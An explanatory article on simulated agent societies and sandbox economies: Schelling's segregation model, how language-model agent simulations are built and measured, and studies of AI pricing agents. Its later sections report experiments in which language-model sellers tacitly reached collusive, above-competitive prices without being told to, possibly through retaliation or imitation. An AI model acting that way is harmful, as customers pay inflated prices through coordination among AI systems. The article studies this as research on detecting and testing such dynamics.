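# Simulated economies and societies of AI agents as tests of structural AI dynamics

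## What is a sandbox economy, and what are simulated agent societies for?

A simulated agent society is a computer experiment in which many AI agents act in one artificial world, such as a market, a town or a company. Researchers write the rules of that world, run it and record what the group does. Social scientists used simulated populations long before modern AI. Since about 2023, many researchers have built the agents on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. At first they mostly used these agents to imitate people, but some now use them to study what might happen in a real economy where AI agents do much of the buying, selling and deciding.

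A language model produces text in reply to text. A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly. At each turn, the program gives the model a description of the situation and some memory of earlier turns, then carries out the action the model chooses, such as posting a price, sending a message or accepting a job. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in much the same way, as a language model plus a traditional program that keeps it running and on task.

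A population of agents is many agents in a shared setting. They may all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and history. Each agent's actions change what the others face next, so we can learn little about the group by testing one agent alone.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The method descends from the agent-based model, a simulation in which group patterns arise from many separate agents following their own rules. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) divides such a model into the agents, the environment they act in, and the interactions among agents and between agents and environment. Schelling worked out the classic example by hand in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), and told readers they could repeat it with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels.

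His simplest version is a line of 70 people, 35 of each kind, in random order. Each person looks at the four nearest neighbours on either side and is content if at least four of those eight are of their own kind. The 26 people who are discontented at the start take turns, from left to right, moving to the nearest place where they would be content. Every move changes other people's neighbourhoods, so some contented people become discontented and some discontented people no longer need to move. Eight people are newly discontented after the first round, and nobody is after the second.

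By then the line has sorted into six solid blocks averaging about 12 members, and 81.5% of neighbours are of the same kind, though nobody asked for more than half. Strictly alternating the two kinds along the line would also have satisfied everybody, so the separation depends on the process of moving as well as on the preferences.

The result was similar on a board of 208 squares, about a third of them empty. At the start, an average of 53% of one group's neighbours and 46% of the other's were of their own kind. In one final arrangement, these figures had risen to about 83% and 80%, and the share of people with no unlike neighbours had risen from roughly 10% to 40%. Changing the order of moves produced quite different maps with much the same general character. Changing how many like neighbours people wanted had a much larger effect. Schelling found only slight segregation when people wanted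 about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, but striking segregation when they wanted half.

He also ran a version in which people wanted three neighbours like themselves and did not care about the other kind. That board ended up about as segregated as the others, with just over 75% like neighbours, so an observer who saw only the final map could not have told the two motives apart. Likewise, a market that looks as if its sellers conspired is weak evidence that they did.

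Schelling's checkerboard model reveals less about actual cities than its fame suggests. Schelling warned that his quantities refer to an artificial board and probably have no numerical counterpart in the real world. He left out organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and acknowledged that his mechanism might rank only third behind them in importance. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America. The model establishes that mild preferences can produce strong separation, but only a particular city's records can show whether they did so there.

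Replacing Schelling's rule with a language model changes what researchers can know about the agents. His rule takes a few lines of code, which count the like neighbours, divide by the total and compare the result with a threshold. Anyone who reads it can predict what an agent will do. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the counting for a single agent and kept the rest of Schelling's model. The language model read descriptions of the neighbours and called small functions to tally them as similar or different. Some of the smaller language models they tried failed at this task. With a larger one, the overall dynamics did not change, but the running time grew enormously.

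That result is reassuring about little beyond the engineering. The board held about 320 agents, only one of which used a language model, and the task had a right answer. The interesting simulations give agents tasks with no right answer, such as deciding what to charge or whom to trust. Blando and colleagues point out that language models in these simulations make errors of meaning, vary randomly and are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and that one agent's error can alter the behaviour of the whole system. Researchers accept these drawbacks because language-model agents can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, and can bargain or argue in ordinary language.

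### Sandbox economies

Tomašev and colleagues define a sandbox economy as "a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another". Such an economy doesn't have to be simulated. In one of their scenarios, personal AI assistants working for two real people try to book the same real holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency that it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

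Sandbox economies can be sorted along two dimensions. The first is origin, meaning whether somebody designs the economy or it emerges as people and firms adopt agents for their own reasons. The second is permeability, the extent to which events inside the sandbox affect the human economy outside, and vice versa. An economy of either origin can have high or low permeability, so there are four combinations.

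Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and permeable economy by default. Agents spread and deal with one another, and money flows freely in and out. At the limit, AI agents simply take part in the existing economy, and a crash among them is a crash for everyone. The nearest precedent in their paper is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers commonly attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another.

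An economy can also be both intentional and permeable. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes one in which agents hold their own cryptographic wallets, own assets and make binding agreements on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no central party controls. People would design the infrastructure, and the market would be open to both humans and agents.

Most of the researchers who coined the term "sandbox economy" have also described how an intentional and largely impermeable one could work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating an agent market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would receive outside data only through vetted gateways, and people would check their outputs before anything took effect in the world. A currency that only agents can use, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money,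 would serve a similar purpose.

The hardest combination to illustrate is an economy that is both emergent and impermeable. *Virtual Agent Economies* says that some separation might arise naturally if humans and AIs found it difficult to transact. One can imagine agents on a software platform trading computing credits that no bank or shop accepts, although nobody planned the separation.

Permeability is a matter of degree. Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless, since it would deliver nothing to the outside world. No single party can set the degree of permeability. One firm that lets its agents pay suppliers in ordinary money makes little difference, but thousands of firms doing so can remove the boundary without any of them having chosen that. The paper cites Schelling here, whose checkerboard model likewise shows how individual choices can add up to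 an outcome nobody chose. Its forecast that the world is drifting towards a vast and permeable agent economy is a starting assumption. The paper cites the rapid adoption of agents and new standards that let them communicate, but does not measure the drift.

A simulated market is an experiment about an economy of this kind, so nobody outside the simulation loses money if every seller in it goes bankrupt. The word "sandbox" is used for both. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) uses it for a software world in which officials could try out a tax reform before enacting it, and *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) calls a simulation a sandbox for policymakers. *Virtual Agent Economies* uses the word in a third sense when it recommends "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised pilots in the real world. In one example, agents manage the energy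 grid of a university campus, where a failure would affect the people using it.

A sealed agent economy built purely for safe experimentation looks very much like a simulation. To tell a live economy from an experiment, it helps to ask whether the agents are trading on anyone's behalf, with resources that a person would miss.

### Structural dynamics

Structural dynamics are changes that come from how many actors interact under shared incentives and rules. They can occur even when no actor is faulty or means harm. Schelling's economic examples were depressions, inflation and bank failures, which savers and borrowers cause without wanting to. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents could similarly produce harmful collective behaviour that can't necessarily be predicted from the known properties of the individual agents. If they are right, a developer could test every agent thoroughly, find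 no problems and still release a population that does damage. Researchers who run simulated societies look for four dynamics.

One is delegation, in which a person or an agent passes a decision or task to another agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of a financial report. One agent takes the assignment, asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures and a fourth to analyse the trend, and then writes the summary. Delegation is useful and not harmful in itself, but longer chains make it harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake. Some writers also fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their participation in the economy, culture and the state.

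Collusion-like pricing is the most familiar to economists. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Each has learned or worked out that undercutting the others is unprofitable. Customers are as badly off as under a secret cartel, but there are no secret meetings for investigators to uncover.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of choices, opinions or outputs across a population. AI agents are unusually prone to it because thousands of them may be copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage for coordination, and it may be, but it also means that if one copy misjudges a loan or a piece of news, the rest may misjudge it in the same way at the same time.

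Finally, institutional failure is the breakdown of shared rules or of a shared resource that those rules should protect. In the standard example, every boat in a fishery has a reason to take a little more than its share, and together they catch all the fish.

### Stand-ins for people, or agents in their own right

Simulated societies have two quite different uses, and a single experiment can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for the other.

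In the older use, each agent stands in for a person. A 2023 survey by Gao and colleagues described the goal of agent-based simulation as mirroring real behaviour. *AgentEconomist* (2026), a recent example, simulates an economy with households, firms, a government and a bank, and its agents start from data about actual households. A researcher can introduce a universal basic income and watch how the agents adjust their work and prices. The researcher hopes to conclude that similar real households would respond in roughly the same way.

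In the newer use, researchers study the agents themselves rather than treating them as stand-ins for people. Zhang and Shang (2026) explicitly distinguish their work in *AI Agent Economics* from human simulation. They gave each of six identical agents 38 units of "energy". An agent used 3 units a day to stay active, plus a little more for every call to its model, and dropped out at zero. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day offered more energy for a verified solution. The agents could talk, vote, compete for office and give energy away, and they were not told what social or economic strategy to follow.

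The main experiment compared six worlds in which the elected agent decided who got the puzzles with six in which the winner had only a title and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Inequality was 0.085 higher where the office carried real power, on an index that combines access to work with energy holdings and is zero at perfect equality, although fewer working days went unallocated there. The evidence is modest, with only six worlds on each side and a p-value of 0.025, exactly the threshold that Zhang and Shang had registered. In four further worlds, they kept the energy balances visible but removed their consequences. Transfers between agents fell to 1, from 41 in the matched worlds, but agents still competed for access to the puzzles.

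Six people might not have behaved like that, but for this experiment it hardly matters. A failure to resemble people does much more damage when agents stand in for people than when the agents themselves are being studied. If agents are far more generous than humans, for example, that difference is an error in a forecast of how households respond to a basic income, but a finding in a study of how AI agents treat one another. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, which puts language-model agents into a variant of Schelling's model, therefore calls parallel experiments with human participants a crucial next step. Testing whether agents behave like people has also become its own line of research.

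The second use requires simulated agents that resemble the ones firms and individuals will actually deploy, in their models, instructions, tools and incentives. Zhang and Shang tested two model families in very small groups, with survival at stake. A supermarket chain's purchasing agent, which has a budget, a manager and a contract to observe, may behave quite differently.

Some parts of these simulations still need to be judged against human behavior. In a permeable economy, AI agents sell to people and work for people, so a simulation of it needs customers and bosses, and researchers often use language models for those roles too. The sellers in such an experiment are the objects of study, while the customers stand in for humans. If the simulated customers never shop around, the sellers may look more powerful than they would be with real customers.

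Some studies fall between the two uses. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) follows 100 agents that jointly sustain a closed economy over weeks. The title is about AI agents, but one of the paper's criticisms of earlier agent societies applies a standard from human economies, namely that they could not test whether prices, wages and wealth react to shocks as they do in a real economy. If wages in such a town failed to follow prices, that would be a defect for a reader who wants a model of people, but it might be the main result for one interested in AI agents.

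## How is a population of language-model agents built, run and measured?

Most of a simulated society is ordinary computer code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the program around each language model its "harness". A result that looks like the behaviour of an AI may therefore depend on a choice somebody made in that code.

### One time step

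Nearly every simulation of this kind repeats a loop like the following.

```
for each run:
    set up the world and the agents
    for each time step:
        for each agent:
            view   = what this agent can see of the world
            recall = memories selected for this step
            prompt = persona + recall + view + instructions
            reply  = language_model(prompt)
            action = parse(reply), or a fallback if that fails
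        world = apply the rules to all the actions
        each agent stores what happened to it
        log everything
```

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early simulated economy that has each of these parts. It has 100 households, and each step represents a month. The state of the world consists of stored numbers, such as savings, wages, the stock of goods and their price.

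In one example, the prompt tells the model that it is Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York. It gives his expected pay, last month's spending and tax, the price of essential goods, his savings and the interest rate. It then asks for his willingness to work this month and the share of his money he will spend on essential goods, each as a number between 0 and 1.

The program turns these numbers into actions. If the model answers 0.9 for work, Adam has a 90% chance of working. Unemployment is therefore, on average, one minus the willingness to work that the model gives. Each working household earns a month's wages and adds 168 units to the stock of goods, one for each hour worked. The program taxes incomes on the 2018 US federal schedule and shares the revenue equally.

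Prices and wages respond to the gap between demand D and the stock of goods G, calculated as (D − G) / max(D, G). If households want 120 units and only 100 exist, the imbalance is 20/120, or about 0.17. The price rises by a random amount of up to a tenth of the imbalance, or 1.7%, and wages rise by up to half as much. A surplus pushes both down. Once a year, a bank resets the interest rate with a standard formula that raises it when inflation is above target and lowers it when unemployment is above its normal level.

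Finally, the program stores the month's exchange with the model for use in the next prompt. At the end of each quarter, it prompts the model to draw conclusions from recent economic conditions.

Households in EconAgent don't set prices, and there are no firms, so the simulation can't show whether sellers would collude. It also treats unemployment oddly. A household that stayed at home is told in its next prompt that it "became unemployed", although nobody dismissed it.

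### The parts a designer chooses

A persona is a description of the role the model plays. Li and colleagues drew ages from US population data, fitted wages to US figures and used the model to generate job titles for each wage band. This method suits agents that stand in for people, whereas a simulated purchasing agent would get a company's instructions.

Giving agents a memory requires additional software. The best-known design comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 agents in a small simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a paragraph about its job and acquaintances, and the program added everything the agent observed to a list in plain English. The list soon became too long for the model to read at every step, so the program scored each memory and gave the model only the highest-scoring ones.

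The score adds three parts, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10, and gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation.

The agents also "reflected". When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the program showed the model the last 100 memories and asked what questions it could answer from them. The program then retrieved relevant memories, asked the model for general insights and stored these as new memories. This happened two or three times a game day, and it changed what the agents did. When an agent called Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named the neighbour he ran into most often if he had only raw observations, but a fellow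 researcher if he also had reflections.

A simulation also needs a way to determine what each action does. This is easy when the action is a number, but harder when an agent can write whatever it likes. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library that uses a "Game Master", named after the referee in tabletop role-playing games. An agent states what it is trying to do. The Game Master, which also runs on a language model, writes what happened as a result and sends the agents whatever they could have observed. It keeps a separate record of quantities that matter to the experiment, such as money or votes, and can reject a payment from an agent that lacks the funds.

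In Concordia, designers can write any part of the Game Master as ordinary code or leave it to the model. For an economic experiment, it seems wise to track at least the money in code, since an arithmetic error by the model would otherwise create or destroy wealth.

The order in which agents act can also affect the results. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes three options in a later version of Concordia. Agents can act simultaneously, like traders submitting orders; in turn, as in a conversation; or at any time, as on social media. If two agents want the last available job and always act in the same order, the earlier one will get it every time, and someone reading the final statistics could mistake this for skill.

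A market also needs a rule for matching buyers with sellers. An auction can collect all bids and offers and find the price at which the amount wanted equals the amount for sale. EconAgent moves its price only a small step towards that level and lets households buy in random order until the goods run out, so those late in the order may get nothing. The choice of rule could therefore determine whether the same agents face shortages.

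Published papers leave out many of these choices. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) checked whether an independent programmer could rebuild 28 published simulations from the papers and their linked materials. In 77% of cases, they could not determine the details of how prompts were built and replies were parsed. None of the 28 fully specified its main call to the language model.

The omissions include how the program handles a reply it cannot interpret. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates agents under pressure to survive, had about three errors per run, and the program handled them with fallback behaviour. So few errors would be harmless in most designs. But if errors were common and the fallback were to do nothing, a faulty parser would make the agents look lazy in the log.

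### What a run costs

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose 1,000 agents act for 100 steps and each uses 3,000 tokens a step. One run then uses 300 million tokens, which cost $600 at $2 per million. Twenty runs under each of two conditions would cost $24,000. Agents that plan, reflect and consult a Game Master call the model several times a step, which raises the cost. Researchers with a fixed budget must therefore choose between more agents, longer histories and more runs.

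One way round this is to train a much smaller model to imitate the language model and make most of the agents' decisions. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) used this method to simulate the spread of opinions through a network of a billion agents. The small model was trained on records of how a language model changed its opinion in sample conversations, and it then made the decisions in the large simulation. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions followed similar paths whether the small model replaced none, some or all of the language model's calls. This supports using it for this task, in which agents agree, disagree or stay neutral. An agent that has to negotiate a contract would be much harder to imitate this way.

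### Turning a history into numbers

The simplest measurements are counts taken from logs, such as sales, bankruptcies or gifts. Park and colleagues counted how many agents had heard about a Valentine's Day party that one Smallville agent was planning. They asked all 25 agents and checked the memory of each one that said yes for the conversation where it had heard. The number that knew rose from one to 13 over two game days, and none had made up its answer. Five of the 12 invited agents came to the party.

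A Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, should not be compared between a group of five agents and a national economy. It is the average difference between all pairs of holdings (counting each agent's zero difference from itself), divided by twice the average holding, so it is 0 when everyone has the same amount. In a tiny population, one transfer can change it a lot. If five agents have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 coins, their Gini coefficient is 0.48. If the richest then gives 6 coins to the poorest, it falls to 0.34, which would be an enormous change for a country. The maximum is also lower in a small population. When one agent owns everything, the coefficient is 0.8 in a population of five and close to 1 in a large one.

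Other outcomes exist only as text. To count threats and deception between agents, researchers often ask a second language model to label the messages. This is fast, but the labelling model makes mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages as threats, it will label 200 out of 10,000 that way. People also need to label a sample by hand so that readers know the error rate. Downes and colleagues want researchers to document every labelling model as carefully as the models that run the agents.

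### Why the run is the unit of evidence

A simulation of 1,000 agents over 100 steps produces 100,000 decisions, but it may amount to a single observation. Downes and colleagues re-ran a game in which pairs drawn from 24 agents repeatedly chose between two letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. The groups tended to settle on one letter, so each run gave only one observation of which letter a group would choose. In the baseline version, 7 of 20 runs settled on M. The 95% confidence interval for that share was 18% to 57%, so the result cannot be distinguished from an even chance of either letter.

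Nearly all the agents in a run chose the same letter because each had adapted to the others, so their choices can't be counted as independent evidence of a preference. Someone who had run the game only once could have wrongly concluded that these agents strongly prefer that letter.

Time steps have the same problem. EconAgent reproduced the Phillips curve, in which wages grow more slowly when unemployment is high. Li and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 with a p-value below 0.01, but each data point is a simulated year that starts with the prices, savings and memories of the year before. The years are therefore not independent, and the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

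The remedy is to reduce each run to one number and compare runs. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) did this with groups of eight agents that shared a model and differed only in a private briefing. In eight runs, the agents discussed a public budget for 30 rounds, and in five others they had the briefings but no discussion. All the agents answered a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after.

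Answers shifted more in every discussion run than in any silent run, with an extra shift of about 0.18 points per personality trait. Of the 1,287 ways to pick eight of the 13 runs, only the actual grouping gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 0.0008. A smaller check had three runs on each side, so its p-value could not have fallen below 0.10 however large the effect.

Published studies vary a good deal in how many times they run a simulation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, with identical settings but different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws), and criticizes earlier studies for relying on a single run. *The Energy Society* used five runs per setting and warns that small differences between settings may mean little. The Smallville figures come from a single two-day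 simulation, so they show that news of a party can spread among such agents, but not how often it would.

Repeating a simulation doesn't remove errors that every run shares. Guan and colleagues ran their billion-agent simulation five times, and the share of agents holding each opinion varied by less than a hundredth of a percent of its average. This result is very precise, but it only describes the behavior of one small network. In a separate experiment on trust, changing the language model changed the average amount of money that agents sent one another. *Shachi* (2025) re-ran EconAgent with several models and found that the simulated economies diverged. Claims about AI agents in general therefore need to be tested with several models as well as many runs.

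### Baselines

When runs differ reliably, a random baseline can help show what caused the difference. It replaces each language model with a program that picks permitted actions at random. If inequality rises just as much among random agents, the rules of the simulated world are producing it. In EconAgent, households that picked their willingness to work at random would produce unemployment of about 50%. With language-model agents, unemployment stayed mostly between 2% and 12%, so their answers clearly affected it.

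A harder test is whether the agents did anything that a simple rule could not. Li and colleagues compared them with decision rules from two older economic models, a mixture of those rules, and agents trained by trial and error to maximize their own benefit. Inflation stayed within 5% of zero after the third year with the language model, but swung much more widely with the alternatives, at times beyond 20%. The older rules also produced a Phillips curve that sloped the wrong way. This is useful evidence that the rules of the simulated world alone did not create the pattern. But the older decision rules came from more complex simulated economies, and may have done worse partly because they were moved to a simpler one. A rule tuned for EconAgent's world, such as "work every month and spend a fixed share of savings", would have been a stronger baseline.

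Claims about the effects of interaction also need a control in which agents do the same amount of work alone. In Zheng and colleagues' control, agents reasoned privately for 30 rounds, with as many model calls as the agents in discussion. Their questionnaire answers shifted about three quarters as much as those of the agents in discussion, and the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39 in the two budget scenarios). Researchers should still count each discussion group as one observation, because its agents read one another's messages.

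## Do pricing agents reach collusive prices without being told to?

Language-model agents in small simulated markets often end up charging well above the competitive price, even when their instructions mention only profit. Proving that they are colluding is harder, because high prices can have other causes. A market simple enough to work out by hand shows when collusion is profitable and what evidence would reveal it.

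### A worked example

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard model in which two sellers set their prices at the same time, period after period. Each seller's sales in a period are

Q = a − b·p + d·p(rival)

where p is its own price. The number a sets the size of the market, b is how many sales a seller loses by raising its price by 1, and d is how many it gains when its rival does so.

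Suppose a = 10, b = 2, d = 1 and each unit costs 1 to make. If the rival charges r, a seller earns most by charging (12 + r)/4. The competitive price is 4, because when both sellers charge 4, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Each sells 6 units at a margin of 3 and earns 18. If the two could set both prices together, they would choose 5.5, and each would sell 4.5 units and earn 20.25.

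At 5.5, however, undercutting is tempting. A seller that drops to 4 sells 7.5 units and earns 22.5, leaving its rival with 13.5. If both then charge 4 for ever, the undercutter has gained 2.25 once and loses 2.25 in every later period. Whether that is worth it depends on the discount factor, which is how much a seller values a dollar of next period's profit compared with a dollar today. Collusion can hold if both sellers' discount factors are at least

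(22.5 − 20.25) / (22.5 − 18) = 0.5

Keppo and colleagues' model allows only two prices, the collusive one and the competitive one. A seller free to choose any price would undercut to 4.375 and earn about 22.78, which raises the threshold to about 0.53. Collusion is easier to sustain at a lower price, and at 5 the threshold is only a third. Collusion is harder to sustain when a price cut may go unnoticed. If the rival notices only half the time, the threshold for 5.5 rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

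The model shows when collusion can last, but not how sellers that never communicate would reach it. Charging 4 forever is also stable, however patient the sellers are. Only experiments can show what prices a particular kind of seller ends up charging.

### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price is in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the profit it earned. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several periods.

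To measure how far sellers get, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a single owner would. Sellers earning 19.8 each in the worked example would score 0.8. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) uses the same ratio with prices in place of profits. The two versions can give very different results. If both sellers in the example charged 7, they would sell 3 units each and earn 18, so the price index would be 2 and the profit index 0. The sellers would earn no more than under competition, even though their customers would pay much higher prices.

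Q-learning learns so slowly that it was not an obvious threat to real markets. When Keppo and colleagues trained such programs, they counted training as finished only after the preferred prices had stayed unchanged for 100,000 periods, which would take 274 years for a shop that changed its prices daily. Language models need no such training, which is why Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them into the same market.

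Each run had two sellers and lasted 300 periods, with a separate GPT-4 agent setting each seller's price. Each agent received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous period. It was given its costs but not the demand formula, and its instructions did not mention that its competitor was a computer. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

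Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt instead encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume.

In this market a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47, and the price that maximizes the sellers' combined profit is 1.92. Over the last 50 periods, agents with the undercutting prompt charged an average of 1.69 and earned 28.6 each, a profit-gain index of about 0.55. Agents with the profit prompt charged significantly more, sometimes above 1.92, and their profits came close to the maximum. The undercutting prompt gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents with each prompt whether a lower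 price than the competitor's would typically sell more, both kinds answered yes 20 times out of 20.

Prices stayed high when demand varied randomly, when products differed in quality and when the agents used a newer model. GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt charged 1.79 on average and captured about 43% of the possible profit gain. Fish and colleagues also tried auctions in which two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition would have left these bidders with no profit. Agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more often.

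Garra repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and got a weaker result. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the joint-profit price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The tendency to charge high prices therefore varies with both the model and the prompt's wording, so testing is needed to tell whether a new pricing agent has it.

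### High prices and collusive strategies

In the worked example, each colluding seller keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. We can't tell from an average price of 1.69 whether GPT-4 agents do anything like this, so Fish and colleagues looked at the agents' plans and at how their prices moved.

Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a language model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices. Fish and colleagues therefore went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose its price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower.

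The two kinds of sentence had opposite effects while everything else about the situation stayed the same, except that the researchers also erased the agents' notes. Erasing the notes can't by itself explain the opposite effects, so this is good evidence that the content of a plan affects the price. It doesn't show that worries about price wars explain most of the overcharge. Even with the undercutting prompt, agents charged about 0.22 more than the competitive price, and very few plans mentioned price wars.

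The evidence from price movements is weaker. For every 1.00 its competitor had cut in the previous period, a seller lowered its price by about 0.10 with the profit prompt and about 0.02 with the undercutting prompt. As Fish and colleagues note, this is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition. In the worked example, the best reply to a rival's price r is (12 + r)/4, so a seller considering only its immediate profit would cut its price by 0.25 whenever its rival cut by 1.00. A price cut in response to a competitor's is evidence of punishment only if it is larger than immediate profit would justify.

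Sellers could also reach high prices by imitating each other. In the worked example, suppose two sellers tend to copy each other and their prices drift from 4 to 5. Each one's profit rises from 18 to 20, so each has evidence that a higher price brings more profit. Neither learns that it would earn still more by undercutting the other, because their prices never differ for long enough. Garra's agents did track each other's prices closely. High prices reached by imitation would harm customers just as much as collusion by threat, but the remedy might differ, since a seller that experimented a little more on its own could end them.

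A forced price cut would help separate these explanations. Researchers could rewind a run, make one seller undercut for a single period and compare the other's response with its most profitable immediate reply. A punishing seller would price below that reply and later return to the high price, while an imitator would match the cut.

### When sellers differ

Fish and colleagues mostly paired identical agents, whereas competing firms may use different models, data and instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested several such differences with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that can run on a firm's own computers. They ran each combination of sellers ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. They ended a run early if it converged, meaning that the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods. Prices can also converge at the competitive level, so convergence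 alone is not a sign of collusion.

"Patient" sellers had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompt, and "myopic" sellers had one of 0. The percentages in the table are relative to 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers.

| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 | Periods to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
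| One sees the rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | never |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | never |
| Language model and adapting Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | never |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, because most of these differences lowered prices. Model size was an exception. When a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) faced one with 14 billion, prices took more than twice as long to converge but ended up almost as high. In the run the paper describes in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually settled near that price.

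In theory, collusion holds only if both sellers are patient, so one myopic seller should end it completely. When the sellers were unequally patient, the overcharge was smaller, but prices were still 10% above the competitive level.

Most of that gap could come from ordinary price leadership, which requires no threats, rather than from weakened collusion. If a patient seller knows that its short-sighted rival will respond to its price, it can gain by charging more, because the rival will then raise its own price, though by less. In this market, the leader's most profitable price is about 1.64 and the rival's best reply is about 1.54, for an average 8% above the competitive price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent settled at 1.65 and the short-sighted one at 1.60.

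In the experiment with unequal data, one seller could see only its own results. In the run described in detail, that seller held its price at about 1.60. The better-informed seller first tried charging more, got no response, and then settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. The theory predicts less collusion here because a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a price cut, although a fall in its own sales would hint at one.

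The figures for three, four and five sellers understate the overcharge, because the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. It is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the overcharges were about 46%, 23% and 15%, rather than 36%, 11% and 3%. The five-seller figure is also based on the lowest price any seller charged in the final period, so the average overcharge was larger still.

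Collusion became harder to sustain with four or five sellers, as economists would expect, but three sellers charged an average of 2.000, and the price that maximizes their joint profit in this market is exactly 2.00. Pairs of sellers priced below their own joint-profit level. The three-seller result may also reflect a bias toward round numbers, which would have produced the same price. Repeating the experiment with costs and demand that put the joint-profit price at, say, 2.13 would help separate the two explanations.

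### What a prompt about patience can show

Keppo and colleagues treat the discount factor in the prompt as a setting that a firm could choose, and don't claim to know how the model processes it. Their experiment shows that instructions about the future can change prices a great deal, but it doesn't establish that the agents weigh future profits as the theory describes.

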